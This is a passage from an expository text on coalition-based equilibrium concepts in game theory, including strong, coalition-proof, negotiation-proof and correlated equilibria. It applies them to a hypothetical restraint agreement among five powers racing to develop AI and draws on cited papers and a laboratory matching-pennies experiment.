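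The five-power game has no strong equilibrium in definite actions. Its two Nash equilibria in definite actions are for all five to restrain and for all five to race. Groups of three or four can break the first, and all five together can break the second, since each would get 10 instead of 4. Liu and colleagues trace such failures to the way a player can belong to several coalitions whose aims conflict. Each of the five powers belongs to the grand coalition, which gains by ending the race, and to ten groups of three or four, which gain by starting one.

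Some kinds of game do have strong equilibria. Bachrach and colleagues cite a result about congestion games, in which each player picks one resource, such as a road or a server, and every resource gets worse as more players use it. These games always have at least one Nash equilibrium in definite actions, and every such equilibrium is strong. Partners get in each other's way, so a group has little to gain by moving together. In the five-power example, by contrast, each additional racer up to the fourth makes racing more profitable for the rest. If each one made it less profitable, no group could do better than a lone racer, so an arrangement that deterred a lone racer would also deter every group. An analyst should therefore ask early whether racers help or hurt one another.

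Allowing players to randomise rarely produces a strong equilibrium in a game that has none in definite actions. Braggion and colleagues prove that games with a strong equilibrium in which anyone randomises have measure zero, meaning that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would produce such a game with probability zero. The same is true if the equilibrium only has to be safe against pairs. Their result for two players suggests why. If both players randomise at a strong equilibrium, one can gain only at the other's expense among the outcomes they might reach, except in degenerate cases where one player's payoff never changes. Without this conflict, both could gain by shifting their probabilities together. Payoffs almost never fit this pattern exactly, and a slight change in one of them breaks it.

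The theorem doesn't rule out a threat to strike with some probability, because it covers only games whose payoffs can all vary independently. In a game with a threat, strategies that differ only in how they respond to a race give the same payoffs as long as nobody races.

Because games often lack a strong equilibrium, Liu and colleagues propose measuring how badly an agreement fails. For each coalition, they calculate the largest average gain per member from deviating, and they look for the agreement whose worst case across coalitions is smallest. Such an agreement always exists. They use the average because they assume that members can share their gains. With the original two strategies, a group of three powers gains 2 per member by leaving the restraint arrangement and a group of four gains 6 per member, so the arrangement's worst case is 6. An analyst can use these gains, but not the count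 of 15 blocking coalitions, to work out how large a deterrent must be. If secret planning and the risk of exposure reduce each member's payoff by more than 2, groups of three no longer gain, and if they reduce it by more than 6, no group does.

### Why an efficient agreement can still fail

Every strong equilibrium is weakly Pareto efficient, which means that no other outcome gives every player more. If one did, the grand coalition would move to it. With two players, a Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto efficient is strong, because the only coalitions are the two individuals and the pair. This can fail with three or more players, because a group of two or more players, but not all of them, may still gain by defecting together. Gaskó, Lung and Dumitrescu (2014), in *Computing Strong Nash Equilibria for Multiplayer Games*, state the result without limiting it to two players, which is a common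 mistake.

*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* gives a counterexample in which three pirates divide 300 coins, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If exactly two defect, they take 150 each and leave the third with nothing. Otherwise, each pirate gets 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, but any two of them can break it by defecting together. This outcome is also efficient, since the pirates always share out all 300 coins and nobody can get more unless someone else gets less.

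If all three pirates defect, they again get 100 each. This too is a Nash equilibrium, because a pirate who switched to cooperation would get nothing. But it is also a strong equilibrium, because two pirates can't cut out a third who is also defecting. The two equilibria give everyone the same payoffs but only one is strong, so a test based only on payoffs, such as the test for efficiency, can't distinguish them.

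The mistake is easy to make about AI restraint because the usual argument for restraint is that everyone would be better off without a race. Suppose restraint is worth 14 to each of the five powers. Their total is then 70, more than in any other outcome, so no other outcome or lottery over outcomes could make all five better off. But any four of them can still get 16 each by racing and leaving the fifth behind.

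### The cost of checking

The number of coalitions roughly doubles with every additional player. Five powers can form 31, ten can form 1,023, and 30 firms could form more than a billion. Gatti and colleagues prove that if the number of players is fixed, the time needed to check an agreement grows only polynomially with the size of the game, even when coalitions may randomise independently. But *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (2012) shows that if the number of players can grow, checking a given agreement is co-NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This holds even if each player has only two actions and is affected by the choices of at most four others.

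Finding out whether a game has any strong equilibrium is harder still. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that, even with three players, this can be as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Gaskó and colleagues tried a search method that improves a population of candidate strategies step by step. In a test game, it found the strong equilibrium in every run with up to ten players, but with 15 players it failed to find it within the same limit on computation.

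The test takes less computation if most players don't affect one another. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for their average-gain measure that breaks a game into small overlapping parts and solves them separately. This would help little in an AI race, since every power's payoff depends on what all the others do. But an arrangement among a handful of states is small enough to check in full, and an analyst can rerun the test on thousands of different payoffs very quickly. For an industry with dozens of firms, the analyst may have to limit the size of the coalitions or treat similar firms as interchangeable, as in the five-power example.

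### Plans that would fall apart

The main objection to the strong test is still the one Moreno and Wooders make, that it counts some deviations that would collapse. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* gives a second version of the pirates' game that adds the option to betray. If two pirates agree to defect and one betrays the other instead, the traitor gets all 300 coins. Each pirate therefore has good reason not to trust a partner, and a plot by two pirates would probably never start. Universal cooperation still fails the strong test, because the two would get 150 coins each if they carried out their plan.

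The lottery among the five powers has the same flaw. The power that draws the losing lot is supposed to restrain itself while the other four race, and it gets 2. If it raced too, it would get 4, and so would everyone else. The other four can foresee this, so they have little reason to join a lottery that will end in a race among all five.

Critics also object that the test assumes unlimited private communication, which Braggion and colleagues list as one reason many consider it too demanding. Feldman and colleagues add that a group may not notice that it could gain by defecting together, especially if it is large. The test can therefore identify a blocking coalition but not estimate how likely it is to defect.

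A cautious planner may still prefer the stricter test. An arrangement that passes it is safe no matter how much the potential deviators trust each other, which outsiders can rarely judge. A joint deviation can also do lasting harm before it collapses. Two governments that start a secret programme and then fall out may already have trained a dangerous model or provoked a round of sabotage, and the others may not return to restraint afterwards. A one-shot game omits this harm unless the analyst includes it in the payoffs.

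A planner who insists on the strong test may be too cautious, rejecting an arrangement that would have held or backing it with a harsher threat than it needed. A harsher threat does more harm if someone carries it out by mistake.

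## Testing against groups that would hold together: coalition-proof equilibrium

A restraint arrangement that fails the strong test still passes the coalition-proof test if every blocking coalition would fall apart. An analyst tests for this by checking whether some members of each coalition would gain by abandoning its plan.

### The definition, one player at a time

Bernheim and colleagues define coalition-proof equilibrium first for one player, then for progressively more players. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) explains the steps in words. With one player, a choice is coalition-proof if no other choice gives that player more.

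With two players, neither can gain by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium, so only a joint move can upset it. A Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium gives both players more. Outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria don't count, because at least one player would abandon them. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore coalition-proof, although mutual cooperation would be better for both. As Moreno and Wooders point out, either player could gain by leaving mutual cooperation, so the prospect of it should not upset an agreement to defect. Where Roussel and colleagues find both a mutual pause and a mutual race stable, only the pause is coalition-proof, because both states prefer it.

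With three players, the analyst takes each pair in turn, holds the third player's strategy fixed, and looks at the two-player game that remains. The pair's part of the agreement must be coalition-proof in that game. An agreement that meets this condition for every pair is self-enforcing. The analyst then compares the self-enforcing agreements and discards any that gives all three players less than another does.

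The same pattern holds in larger games. Shinohara (2020) gives the general definition in *A theory of coalition-proofness and its applications*. For an agreement s among n players and a coalition C, let s_C be the members' part of the agreement and s_−C everyone else's part.

- If n = 1, s is coalition-proof when it gives the player the highest payoff available.
- If n > 1, s is self-enforcing when, for every coalition C smaller than the whole group, s_C is coalition-proof in the game that C's members face while the others play s_−C.
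- If n > 1, s is coalition-proof when it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing agreement t has u_i(t) > u_i(s) for every player i.

The definition refers to itself but isn't circular, because each step down concerns a smaller group and the chain ends with single players.

Moreno and Wooders give an equivalent definition that is easier to apply. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes all the smaller coalition's members better off.

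For this test, the analyst starts with the blocking coalitions that the strong test found and checks whether any smaller group inside each one would gain by breaking away. A coalition of three contains six smaller groups, and a coalition of four contains fourteen. If a group would gain, the analyst has to check that group the same way, because a breakaway that would itself collapse does not threaten the coalition's plan.

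### A three-player game

*Whom are you talking with?* (Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues, 2014) analyses a game in which three players each choose X or Y, and also tests it in a laboratory.

| Choices | Payoff to each player who chose X | Payoff to each player who chose Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three X | 8 | – |
| Two X, one Y | 0 | 0 |
| One X, two Y | 0 | 16 |
| All three Y | – | 4 |

We can think of X as restraint. The players do well if all three choose it, and a lone defector leaves everyone badly off, including itself. But two defectors can do very well at the expense of the third player.

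All-X and all-Y are both Nash equilibria, since a player who switches alone falls to 0, from 8 in all-X and from 4 in all-Y. Neither is strong, because any two players in all-X can switch to Y together and get 16 each, and all three players in all-Y can switch to X together and get 8 each.

The coalition-proof test treats these two escapes differently. Suppose two players leave all-X for Y. If one of them goes back to X, it gets 0 instead of 16, so neither will. The deviation is self-enforcing, so all-X fails the test.

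Now suppose all three players try to leave all-Y for all-X. Once they agree on X, any two of them can gain by switching back to Y, and we have just seen that such a pair would hold together. The plan to move to X is therefore not self-enforcing, so it doesn't disqualify all-Y. No pair wants to leave all-Y either, because two players who switch to X while the third stays with Y get 0 each. So all-Y is coalition-proof, even though each player gets 4 there and would get 8 at all-X.

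The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses X with a probability of about 80% and expects 5.18. This equilibrium fails too, because two players who agreed on Y for certain would expect about 13.7 each, and neither would want to go back to X.

### The five powers

Under the strong test, 15 coalitions in the five-power example could break the arrangement by racing: ten groups of three and five groups of four. The next table shows what happens to members of a racing group who return to restraint.

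| Racing group | Payoff to each if all keep racing | Payoff to the one who returns | Payoff to each of two who return | Payoff to each of three who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 powers | 12 | 6 | 8 | – |
| 4 powers | 16 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If one of three racers returns, the other two are still racing and have a 40% chance of success, so the one that returns expects 6. If two return, they face a lone racer and expect 8 each. Both figures are below 12, so nobody breaks away, and randomising can't help because 12 is the most any member can get while at least one partner races. A group of four is even more secure. All 15 coalitions would hold together, so the restraint arrangement fails this test as well.

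The coalition-proof test excludes the grand coalition's lottery, but in this example it still gives the same result for restraint as the strong equilibrium test, whatever restraint is worth. This is because a power that deserts a profitable racing group always ends up with less than one that stays.

The other Nash equilibrium in definite actions is for all five to race, at 4 each. Many groups would like to leave it.

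| Powers that return to restraint | Payoff to each of them | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | It loses, so it doesn't return |
| 2 | 4 | They gain nothing by returning |
| 3 | 6 | Any one gains by racing again, for 12 |
| 4 | 8 | Any two gain by racing again, for 12 each |
| 5 | 10 | Any three gain by racing again, for 12 each |

The row for four powers shows why checking single members isn't enough. If one of the four goes back to racing, it still gets 8. But if two go back together, they get 12 each, and neither would then desert the other for a payoff of 6. So the four powers' plan to leave the race fails, as does every other plan that would benefit its members. Universal racing is coalition-proof, and it is the only such outcome in definite actions, because no outcome where some powers race and others restrain is even a Nash equilibrium.

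The result changes at one point, when the value of restraint to each power reaches 16. Below that, universal racing is the only coalition-proof outcome in definite actions. At 16, no group gains by racing any more, so the five powers can leave the race together and expect the agreement to last, which makes restraint coalition-proof and universal racing no longer so. A government that slightly overestimated the value of restraint could therefore mistake an arrangement that leads to a race for one that ends it.

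### When the two tests disagree

The coalition-proof test is stricter than the Nash test and less strict than the strong test. In a modified version of the five-power example, the strong and coalition-proof tests give different results for restraint. Suppose any racer can lock its partners out at the last moment and keep the whole prize, but if more than one tries, nobody gets it. Three powers that race together honestly still expect 12 each, so restraint still fails the strong test. But a member that locks the other two out raises its own expected payoff to 52 and cuts theirs to −8. Each member can gain this way, so the plan to race honestly is not self-enforcing. A plan that settles in advance who will take the prize doesn't work either, because the others would refuse to join. The same applies to groups of four, where a power that locks out its partners expects 76 instead of 16, so restraint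 passes the coalition-proof test.

Cooperation among the pirates in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* also passes this test once they can betray each other. An analyst therefore needs to know not only how much the potential racers could gain together, but also who would hold the model weights and whether one partner could shut the others out or secretly copy what they had built.

Some games don't require the check against groups, because every Nash equilibrium passes it. One example is the standard model of oligopoly. Bernheim and Whinston studied it in their companion paper, along with entry deterrence and cooperation over a limited number of rounds. Shinohara reports a theorem, which he proved with Quartieri, for games in which each player chooses a number and the others' choices affect a player only through their total. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game is coalition-proof if a higher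 total never leads a player to choose a higher number, and if a player's choosing a higher number always helps or always hurts the others.

The firms in such a market could all profit by cutting production together, but each would then raise its own production while its partners held back. A cartel is therefore not self-enforcing, and the ordinary competitive outcome passes the coalition-proof test. If AI development followed this pattern, an arrangement that deterred every lone racer would pass automatically too. The five-power example violates both conditions, because a power has more reason to race when two or three others are racing, and an extra racer helps some powers while hurting others.

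### What a pass doesn't guarantee

Universal racing passes the test, even though it gives the five powers 20 in total and restraint would give them 50. An outcome is coalition-proof if no group has a better plan that its members would keep, which doesn't make the outcome desirable. Here, every attempt to restore restraint fails because the powers would still be tempted to race.

The test can also pick out good outcomes, as it does in the auctions that Bernheim and Whinston study. Suppose two bidders want an object that the seller can split in two. Bidder A values the first part at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8, while B's values are 5, 6 and 7. In one Nash equilibrium, both offer 7 for the whole and nothing for the parts. A gets the object and gains 1, while B gains nothing. Neither has a reason to bid for a part when the other doesn't. Both can do better by agreeing to bid for different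 parts, and neither has a reason to break that agreement afterwards. In the coalition-proof equilibrium, A pays 1 for the first part and B pays 2 for the second, so they gain 5 and 4. The object's total value to its owners rises from 8 to 12, though the seller's revenue falls from 7 to 3.

Bernheim and Whinston prove that every coalition-proof equilibrium of an auction like this leads to an efficient choice. That result does not carry over to the five powers, because some of them would break the agreement that is best for all five.

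The tests also don't measure how well an agreement withstands mistakes. In an example Shinohara gives, two players get 3 each if both keep to an agreement. A player who hedges still gets 3 if the other keeps to it, and gets 2 instead of 1 if the other hedges too. The agreement passes both tests because no outcome gives either player more than 3. But a player who doubts the other has reason to hedge, since hedging never leaves it worse off and protects it if the other hedges. Two governments might therefore honour such an agreement for years but abandon it as soon as a rumour made one doubt the other.

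### Games with no coalition-proof outcome

Moreno and Wooders describe a three-player version of matching pennies that has no coalition-proof equilibrium. In *Coalitional Rationalizability*, Ambrus (2006) gives an example closer to bargaining over a settlement. Three players vote in secret on how to divide a dollar. If at least two vote for the same division, it takes effect, and otherwise the dollar is lost. Each player also gets a $100 bonus if all three vote for divisions that give everyone at least a quarter.

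The bonus makes it foolish to vote for anything less generous. But in any generous division, some two players get at most two-thirds of the dollar between them. They could agree to leave the third player exactly a quarter and share the remaining three-quarters so that both are better off. Neither would break this new agreement, because a player who changed their vote would lose the dollar or bring back the old division. The same reasoning applies to the new division, so no settlement lasts.

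If an analyst finds no coalition-proof outcome, the test can't identify a stable agreement, but that doesn't show whether the players will race. Moreno and Wooders give a condition that guarantees a coalition-proof outcome. The analyst deletes each player's strategies that are always worse than some alternative, then repeats the step with what remains. If one of the surviving outcomes is at least as good for every player as all the others, it is coalition-proof. This doesn't help in the five-power example, where nothing can be deleted because racing and restraint are each the better choice in some circumstances.

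Moreno and Wooders also extend the definition to correlated strategies. They argue that players who can talk can correlate their actions even without a device for drawing lots. In one of their examples, two firms consider entering a market that has room for one. If each enters with a probability of one half, each expects to lose 0.5. These strategies are coalition-proof under the original definition. But the firms can reduce the expected loss to about 0.31 if they first announce their intentions, chosen partly at random, and follow them whenever only one says it will enter. Correlation gives players more possible agreements and also more ways to deviate, so an agreement that passes one version of the test may fail the other.

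### Outsiders who can respond

The main objection to coalition-proofness is that it restricts who may deviate a second time. Only members of the deviating group can break away from its plan. A member can't leave and make a new deal with an outsider, and outsiders can't change their own strategies when they see the deviation.

*Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* (Xue, 1999) uses a three-player example to show that the coalition-proof test can give the wrong answer. The players begin at an equilibrium with payoffs of 2, 2 and 1. The first two can switch strategies together and get 3 each, which leaves the third with 0. Neither gains by abandoning this plan on its own, so the original agreement isn't coalition-proof. But the third player can then switch as well, which raises its own payoff to 1, gives the second player 4 and leaves the first with 1. If the first player foresees this, it won't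 join the initial switch.

The five powers face the same difficulty. When three race, the two enforcers expect 4 each. If one of them joined the race, it would get 16, and the last power would then rather race for 4 than restrain for 2. The three who started the race would gain if only one enforcer joined, but with all five racing they get 4 each, less than the 10 they gave up.

Xue's alternative is meant for players who negotiate openly before they act. A coalition announces what its members will do if the others keep their strategies. Any other coalition, including one that mixes members with outsiders, can respond with its own announcement, and this continues until nobody wants to object. The players look ahead to how the exchange will end, and since their agreements aren't binding, it can end only at a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is negotiation-proof if no coalition can start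 an exchange that ends at another negotiation-proof equilibrium which all its members prefer.

This reverses the verdict on restraint. In definite actions, negotiation in the five-power game can end only at restraint, where each power gets 10, or at universal racing, where each gets 4. No power would start an exchange from restraint, because it could only lower its payoff from 10 to 4. From universal racing, all five would gladly announce a return to restraint. Restraint is therefore negotiation-proof, and universal racing isn't. For the same reason, all-X replaces all-Y in the three-player game.

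Which verdict applies depends on what the remaining two powers could learn and do. If they hear of the plan early enough to start serious programmes, the three have little to gain by racing. If the three plan in secret, or have a head start too large to make up, the others respond too late and the coalition-proof result stands. An analyst who believes outsiders would respond in time can also include that response in the powers' strategies. If every power's strategy included "race if three or more others do", a group of three or four racers would expect 4 each, and the coalition-proof test would take this into account.

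Xue also criticises the definition for treating players as short-sighted. In an example he takes from Michael Chwe, two players could leave an equilibrium worth 2 each for an outcome worth 3 each. The coalition-proof test rejects their plan because one of them could then switch again. But this second switch would raise both payoffs to 4, so it gives the partner little reason to refuse the plan. After the second switch, however, the partner could switch too, which would give it 5 and leave the other player with nothing. The test misses this step because it doesn't let anyone else respond once a single player has broken away.

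### Regrouping, and other definitions of a group that holds

*An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set* (Chander, 2015) deals with members who leave a deviating group to join outsiders. In its example, two firms emit smoke that reduces the profits of a nearby laundry. All three together can earn $40,000, and they agree to give the first firm $5,250, the second $9,750 and the laundry $25,000. The second firm and the laundry can earn $36,000 as a pair, so they might leave and take $10,000 and $26,000. But this leaves the first firm with $3,000, and it can offer the second a better deal. The two firms can earn $15,000 together, enough to give the first $4,000 and the second $11,000. The laundry would then be alone with $24,000, less than the $25,000 it had under the original agreement.

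Chander calls a deviation credible if no other credible deviation defeats it, including those by groups that combine members of the deviating group with outsiders. He avoids circularity by defining all the credible deviations at once, as a set. No deviation in the set defeats another in the set, and every deviation outside it is defeated by at least one inside.

His approach suits cases where players can pay one another, because it gives each group a fixed total that its members can divide as they like. In an AI race, what a group can earn also depends on what outsiders do, so an analyst can't apply the definition without further assumptions. But we can still check whether the enforcers could pay racers to stop. Suppose three powers are racing and the other two are enforcers. If the enforcers try to pay one racer to stop, the three of them have 20 in total while it races and only 18 if it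 stops, so no payment suits them all. If they try to pay two racers, the four have 32 in total either way. Only a deal with all three racers creates a gain, because the five together have 44 during the race and 50 under restraint. Each racer would need to be paid at least 2 to stop.

Regrouping could therefore end this race, but it would reward the powers that started it. The new deal would not be secure either, because any four powers can expect 64 between them by racing, more than the total of 50 that restraint provides. If one racer's return were worth more to the enforcers, for example because that racer knew where its partners had hidden their data centres, the enforcers might be able to split the group by paying one member.

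The semi-strong equilibrium in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* is a simpler alternative, with one level of checking instead of a chain of deviations within deviations. A joint deviation counts against an equilibrium if all members gain and no single member could gain more by changing its strategy again. Further deviations by two or more members together are irrelevant to the test. A semi-strong equilibrium is always coalition-proof, but the reverse isn't true.

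Restraint among the five powers fails this test as well, because no single racer wants to leave a group of three. Universal racing now fails too. If all five return to restraint, none gains by racing alone, so their plan counts as a valid deviation. The game then has no semi-strong equilibrium in definite actions. This version is the better guide if groups can form once, perhaps at a summit, but their members can't easily form secret factions afterwards. It also requires much less checking.

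Ambrus departs furthest from the original. He objects that coalition-proofness restricts which groups can reach agreements in debatable ways, and that even with these restrictions a coalition-proof equilibrium sometimes doesn't exist. In his alternative, coalitional rationalizability, a group agrees only to avoid certain strategies, not to play exact ones. It does so when every member expects a higher payoff under the agreement than under any belief that would lead that member to play one of the avoided strategies. This comparison holds each member's belief about outsiders fixed. Once some strategies are gone, groups may find others to avoid, and the process continues until no group wants to exclude any more. Some strategies always remain. In the dollar game, the players avoid every division that gives anyone less than a quarter, though nobody can predict which of the remaining divisions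 will win.

In the X/Y game this reasoning again leads to all-Y, as Grandjean and colleagues note. Any two players do better by agreeing to avoid X, whatever they expect of the third, and since every pair can reason this way, only Y remains. The five powers also end up racing if each treats the choices of the two powers outside its group of three as independent. A power might instead believe that those two will either both race or both restrain, with equal chances. It would then expect 8 whether its group of three all raced or all restrained, so the group would gain nothing by giving up restraint, and the method would exclude neither restraint nor racing.

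## Deciding who can talk privately, and what experiments show

Fifteen groups could break restraint in the five-power example, but only if their members can first agree to race. Both tests assume that they can, however hostile the members are and however closely others watch them. An analyst who knows that some powers could never plan together can rerun the tests without the groups that would require them to do so.

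### Leaving out groups that can't form

*Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) adapted the coalition-proof test to cases like this. In this version, the analyst can restrict the set of possible coalitions in any way. A group that can't confer can't break the agreement or break away from a larger group's plan.

Suppose a group of powers can form only if every pair of its members can talk privately. The next table shows how many groups could still gain by racing.

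| Private channels among the five powers | Groups of three | Groups of four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair can talk | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| One pair can't talk | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Two separate pairs can't talk | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A bloc of three and a bloc of two, with no channel between them | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two blocs of two and one isolated power | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feuds protect the arrangement less than the table suggests, because when two powers refuse to speak to each other but both speak to a third, all three can still plan together through it. Once we allow go-betweens, the totals of 9 and 4 both return to 15. The last two rows do not change, because no private channel connects one bloc to another. An analyst should therefore look for blocs with no links between them, and give less weight to bad relations between particular governments.

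Privacy can also be partial. Suppose the other powers sometimes discover a plan in time to start racing too, which leaves everyone with a payoff of 4. A group of three then gains only if the chance of discovery is below 25%, and a group of four only if it is below 50%. But a group of four has six pairs of members who must talk, rather than three. If each pair's talks have the same independent chance of exposing the plan, a chance of about 9% per pair deters every group of three, and about 11% also deters every group of four.

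Cutting a private channel never weakens an arrangement under the strong test, since it only removes possible deviations, but it can do so under the coalition-proof test. Suppose the racers divide control of their model so that any two partners can lock the others out together, but nobody can do it alone. Three powers that race honestly still expect 12 each, but two of them could secretly agree to lock out the third and expect 22 each. In a group of four, two partners who did this would expect 36 each instead of 16. The powers can foresee this, so no racing group would hold together, and restraint passes the coalition-proof test. Now suppose that three powers can meet as a trio but no two of them can talk alone. Nobody can arrange the lock-out, so the trio holds together and restraint fails the test.

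For a similar reason, a rule that the powers talk only when all five are present could sustain restraint. If everyone is racing, the five can agree to stop. No pair or trio can then plan to start again, and a power that raced alone would get 4 instead of 10, so the agreement would last. Under this rule, restraint passes the coalition-proof test and universal racing fails it. The result is the reverse when every group can confer.

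The X/Y game changes in the same way. If the three players can talk only in front of everyone, no pair can arrange to switch to Y, so all-X becomes coalition-proof instead of all-Y.

### Partners who randomise together

Private talk also lets partners make a joint random choice without outsiders learning the result. Moreno and Wooders use a three-player version of matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails, to show why this matters.

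| Outcome | Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose the same | Each wins 1 | Loses 2 |
| Any other outcome | Each loses 1 | Wins 2 |

Players 1 and 2 are like partners who must take the same one of two routes, and player 3 is like a guard who can leave only one route open. The partners succeed if both pick the open route.

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, the partners both choose one side and player 3 chooses the other. Neither partner can gain by switching alone, because the three choices would still not match. But if both switch, they win 1 each, and neither would then deviate because 1 is the highest payoff in the game. In the third equilibrium, each player tosses a separate coin. All three coins match a quarter of the time, so each partner expects to lose 0.5. If the partners agree on heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and expect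 0. Neither would break this agreement, since a partner who chose tails would be sure to lose. In every Nash equilibrium, the partners can therefore both gain by switching to an agreement that neither would break, so the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium as long as players choose independently.

The partners can do better by tossing one coin between them and both following it, while player 3 tosses another. Everyone then expects 0. A partner who ignores the shared coin causes a mismatch and loses. Player 3 can't predict the partners' coin, so it gets 0 on average whichever side it chooses. The partners can't predict player 3's coin either, so they can't gain by deviating together. No group that includes player 3 can agree on a change, because whatever player 3 gains, the partners lose. This correlated strategy survives every joint deviation, so it passes even the correlated version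 of the strong test. Moreno and Wooders prove that no other strategy in the game passes the coalition-proof version.

An analyst who considered only independent choices would have concluded that nothing in this game is stable. Such an analyst could also make the opposite mistake of calling an outcome stable when it isn't, because players who randomise together can sustain a conspiracy against it. The five-power lottery collapses because the loser of the draw knows it has lost and races too.

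Suppose a go-between draws the lots and tells each power privately what to do. One time in ten, it tells all five to restrain. Otherwise it picks one power at random to restrain and tells the other four to race. A power told to restrain can't be sure it has lost the draw, because there is a 36% chance that everyone else is restraining too. It expects about 4.9 if it obeys and 4 if it races, so it obeys. A power told to race expects 16 and also obeys. Before the draw, each power expects about 12.9, more than the 10 it gets from restraint.

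So the rule about open sessions protects restraint only if nobody can send the powers private instructions. Five rival governments would struggle to find a go-between, because each would have to trust it to pick the victim fairly and keep the result secret.

### Planning before or after instructions arrive

When an agreement involves private instructions, the result of the test can depend on when groups make their plans. Moreno and Wooders let groups plan only before their members read any instructions. They describe a mediator who draws everyone's actions according to the agreement and mails each player an instruction in a sealed envelope. The members of a deviating group forward their envelopes, unopened, to a mediator of their own. This second mediator reads all the instructions, chooses new actions for the group and mails out new instructions, after which nobody talks.

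Einy and Peleg (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria*, instead let groups plan joint defections after their members have learned what they are supposed to do. By then each player has some idea of how well it is likely to do, and one that expects to do well is hard to recruit.

Moreno and Wooders use the game of Chicken to show the difference. Two players each swerve or drive straight on. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. Under one agreement, a mediator picks each of the three outcomes in which somebody swerves with probability 1/3, so each player averages 5. Under another, the mediator picks the outcome in which both swerve with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4, which raises the average to 5.25. Neither player can gain by disobeying alone under either agreement.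 If the players can plan together before the mediator instructs them, they will switch from the first agreement to the second, so the first isn't coalition-proof. In Einy and Peleg's version, they plan after receiving their instructions, and the first agreement is coalition-proof because a player told to drive on already expects 7, the highest possible payoff, and won't agree to any change.

Einy and Peleg's version isn't always the more lenient one. In another example from Moreno and Wooders, three players have an agreement worth 0 to each. They could instead draw lots for a prize of 2, with the two losers helping the winner. The losers could also betray the winner and take 1 each, leaving the winner with −2. If players plan before the draw, two of them can agree to betray the third whenever it wins, so the lottery is unreliable and the original agreement survives. In Einy and Peleg's version,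 a plan has to benefit its members whatever their instructions are, and each of the two plotters would refuse a change when it wins the prize itself. The lottery therefore counts as reliable and upsets the original agreement.

Under plain restraint, timing does not affect what the powers know, because each has the same instruction and knows that the others have it too. Timing does matter for arrangements with a secret random element, such as surprise inspections, and for conspiracies like the private lottery.

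The two versions also treat false reports differently. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies is dealt a side that only it can see, instead of choosing one. It reports the side to a mediator, who tells player 2 to match the report and player 3 to choose the opposite, so that player 3 always wins. Einy and Peleg assume that groups start planning only after player 1 has reported truthfully. By then it is too late for players 1 and 2 to plan a lie, so the agreement passes. But if they can plan before the report, player 1 can lie and player 2 can do the opposite of what it is told, and all three sides then match every time. A restraint arrangement in which powers declare their own computing capacity could have the same weakness, because two partners might mislead the inspectors by coordinating declarations that each look plausible alone.

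Allowing correlated strategies doesn't guarantee that a stable agreement exists. Moreno and Wooders describe a three-player game, taken from Einy and Peleg, in which no correlated strategy is coalition-proof. Under any agreement that single players would keep, the worst-off player gets at most about 1.7. That player can always find a partner who is getting no more than 2.6, and together they can switch to an outcome that gives them 2 and 3 respectively. Neither then has a reason to break their new agreement. *Correlated equilibria, incomplete information and coalitional deviations* finds that when players plan after their instructions arrive, even a two-player game may have no coalition-proof outcome. It also proves that one always exists in some kinds of game, such as those where each player has two actions and players' actions benefit one another. The five-power game isn't of this kind,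 because a power that races helps its fellow racers and hurts everyone else.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the negative result to coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser standard under which players must decide whether to deviate before they see their instructions and can't use those instructions if they do. Even under this standard, a game with only three players may have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

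### Matching pennies in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) tested whether people who can talk behave as the correlated version predicts. They had 69 groups of three play matching pennies once for money. The players chose between a circle and a square instead of "heads" and "tails", which might have made them think of tossing a coin. If all three chose the same shape, the two allies earned $7.50 each. Otherwise, the third player earned $15.

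Before choosing, the players exchanged typed messages for 15 minutes. Each had a chat window for the whole group and a private one for each of the other two players. They didn't know who was in their group, and the experimenters monitored the messages to make sure nobody revealed their identity.

| | Allies chose the same figure | Allies won |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria in definite actions | 100% | 0% |
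| Nash equilibrium with separate coins | 50% | 25% |
| Correlated strategy with a shared coin | 100% | 50% |
| Result in 69 plays | 86% | 45% |

The allies won 31 times, which is not significantly different from half. Moreno and Wooders firmly rejected the 25% expected if each player had flipped a separate coin, and also rejected the possibility that different groups had played different Nash equilibria. The allies' choices were strongly linked to each other but not to the third player's, as expected if the allies had agreed in private what to play.

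The allies failed to match in 10 plays, and the transcripts suggest why. In four, one ally proposed a change at the last minute and left the other unsure what to do. In three, a player chose a different figure from the one the pair had agreed on. One player seems to have misunderstood the game, one pair spent the whole 15 minutes discussing strategy without picking a figure, and one pair apparently didn't see the point of matching.

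Moreno and Wooders then allowed for mistakes by assuming that each player sometimes picks a figure at random. With an error rate of about 16%, the shared-coin strategy fits the data well, while no mixture of the Nash equilibria does. Mistakes became rarer with practice. In extra sessions, 60 people played three times each, with new partners every time. The estimated error rate was about 15% for first plays, including those in the main experiment, and 2.5% for later ones. The allies won 31 of the 60 plays in these extra sessions, again close to half.

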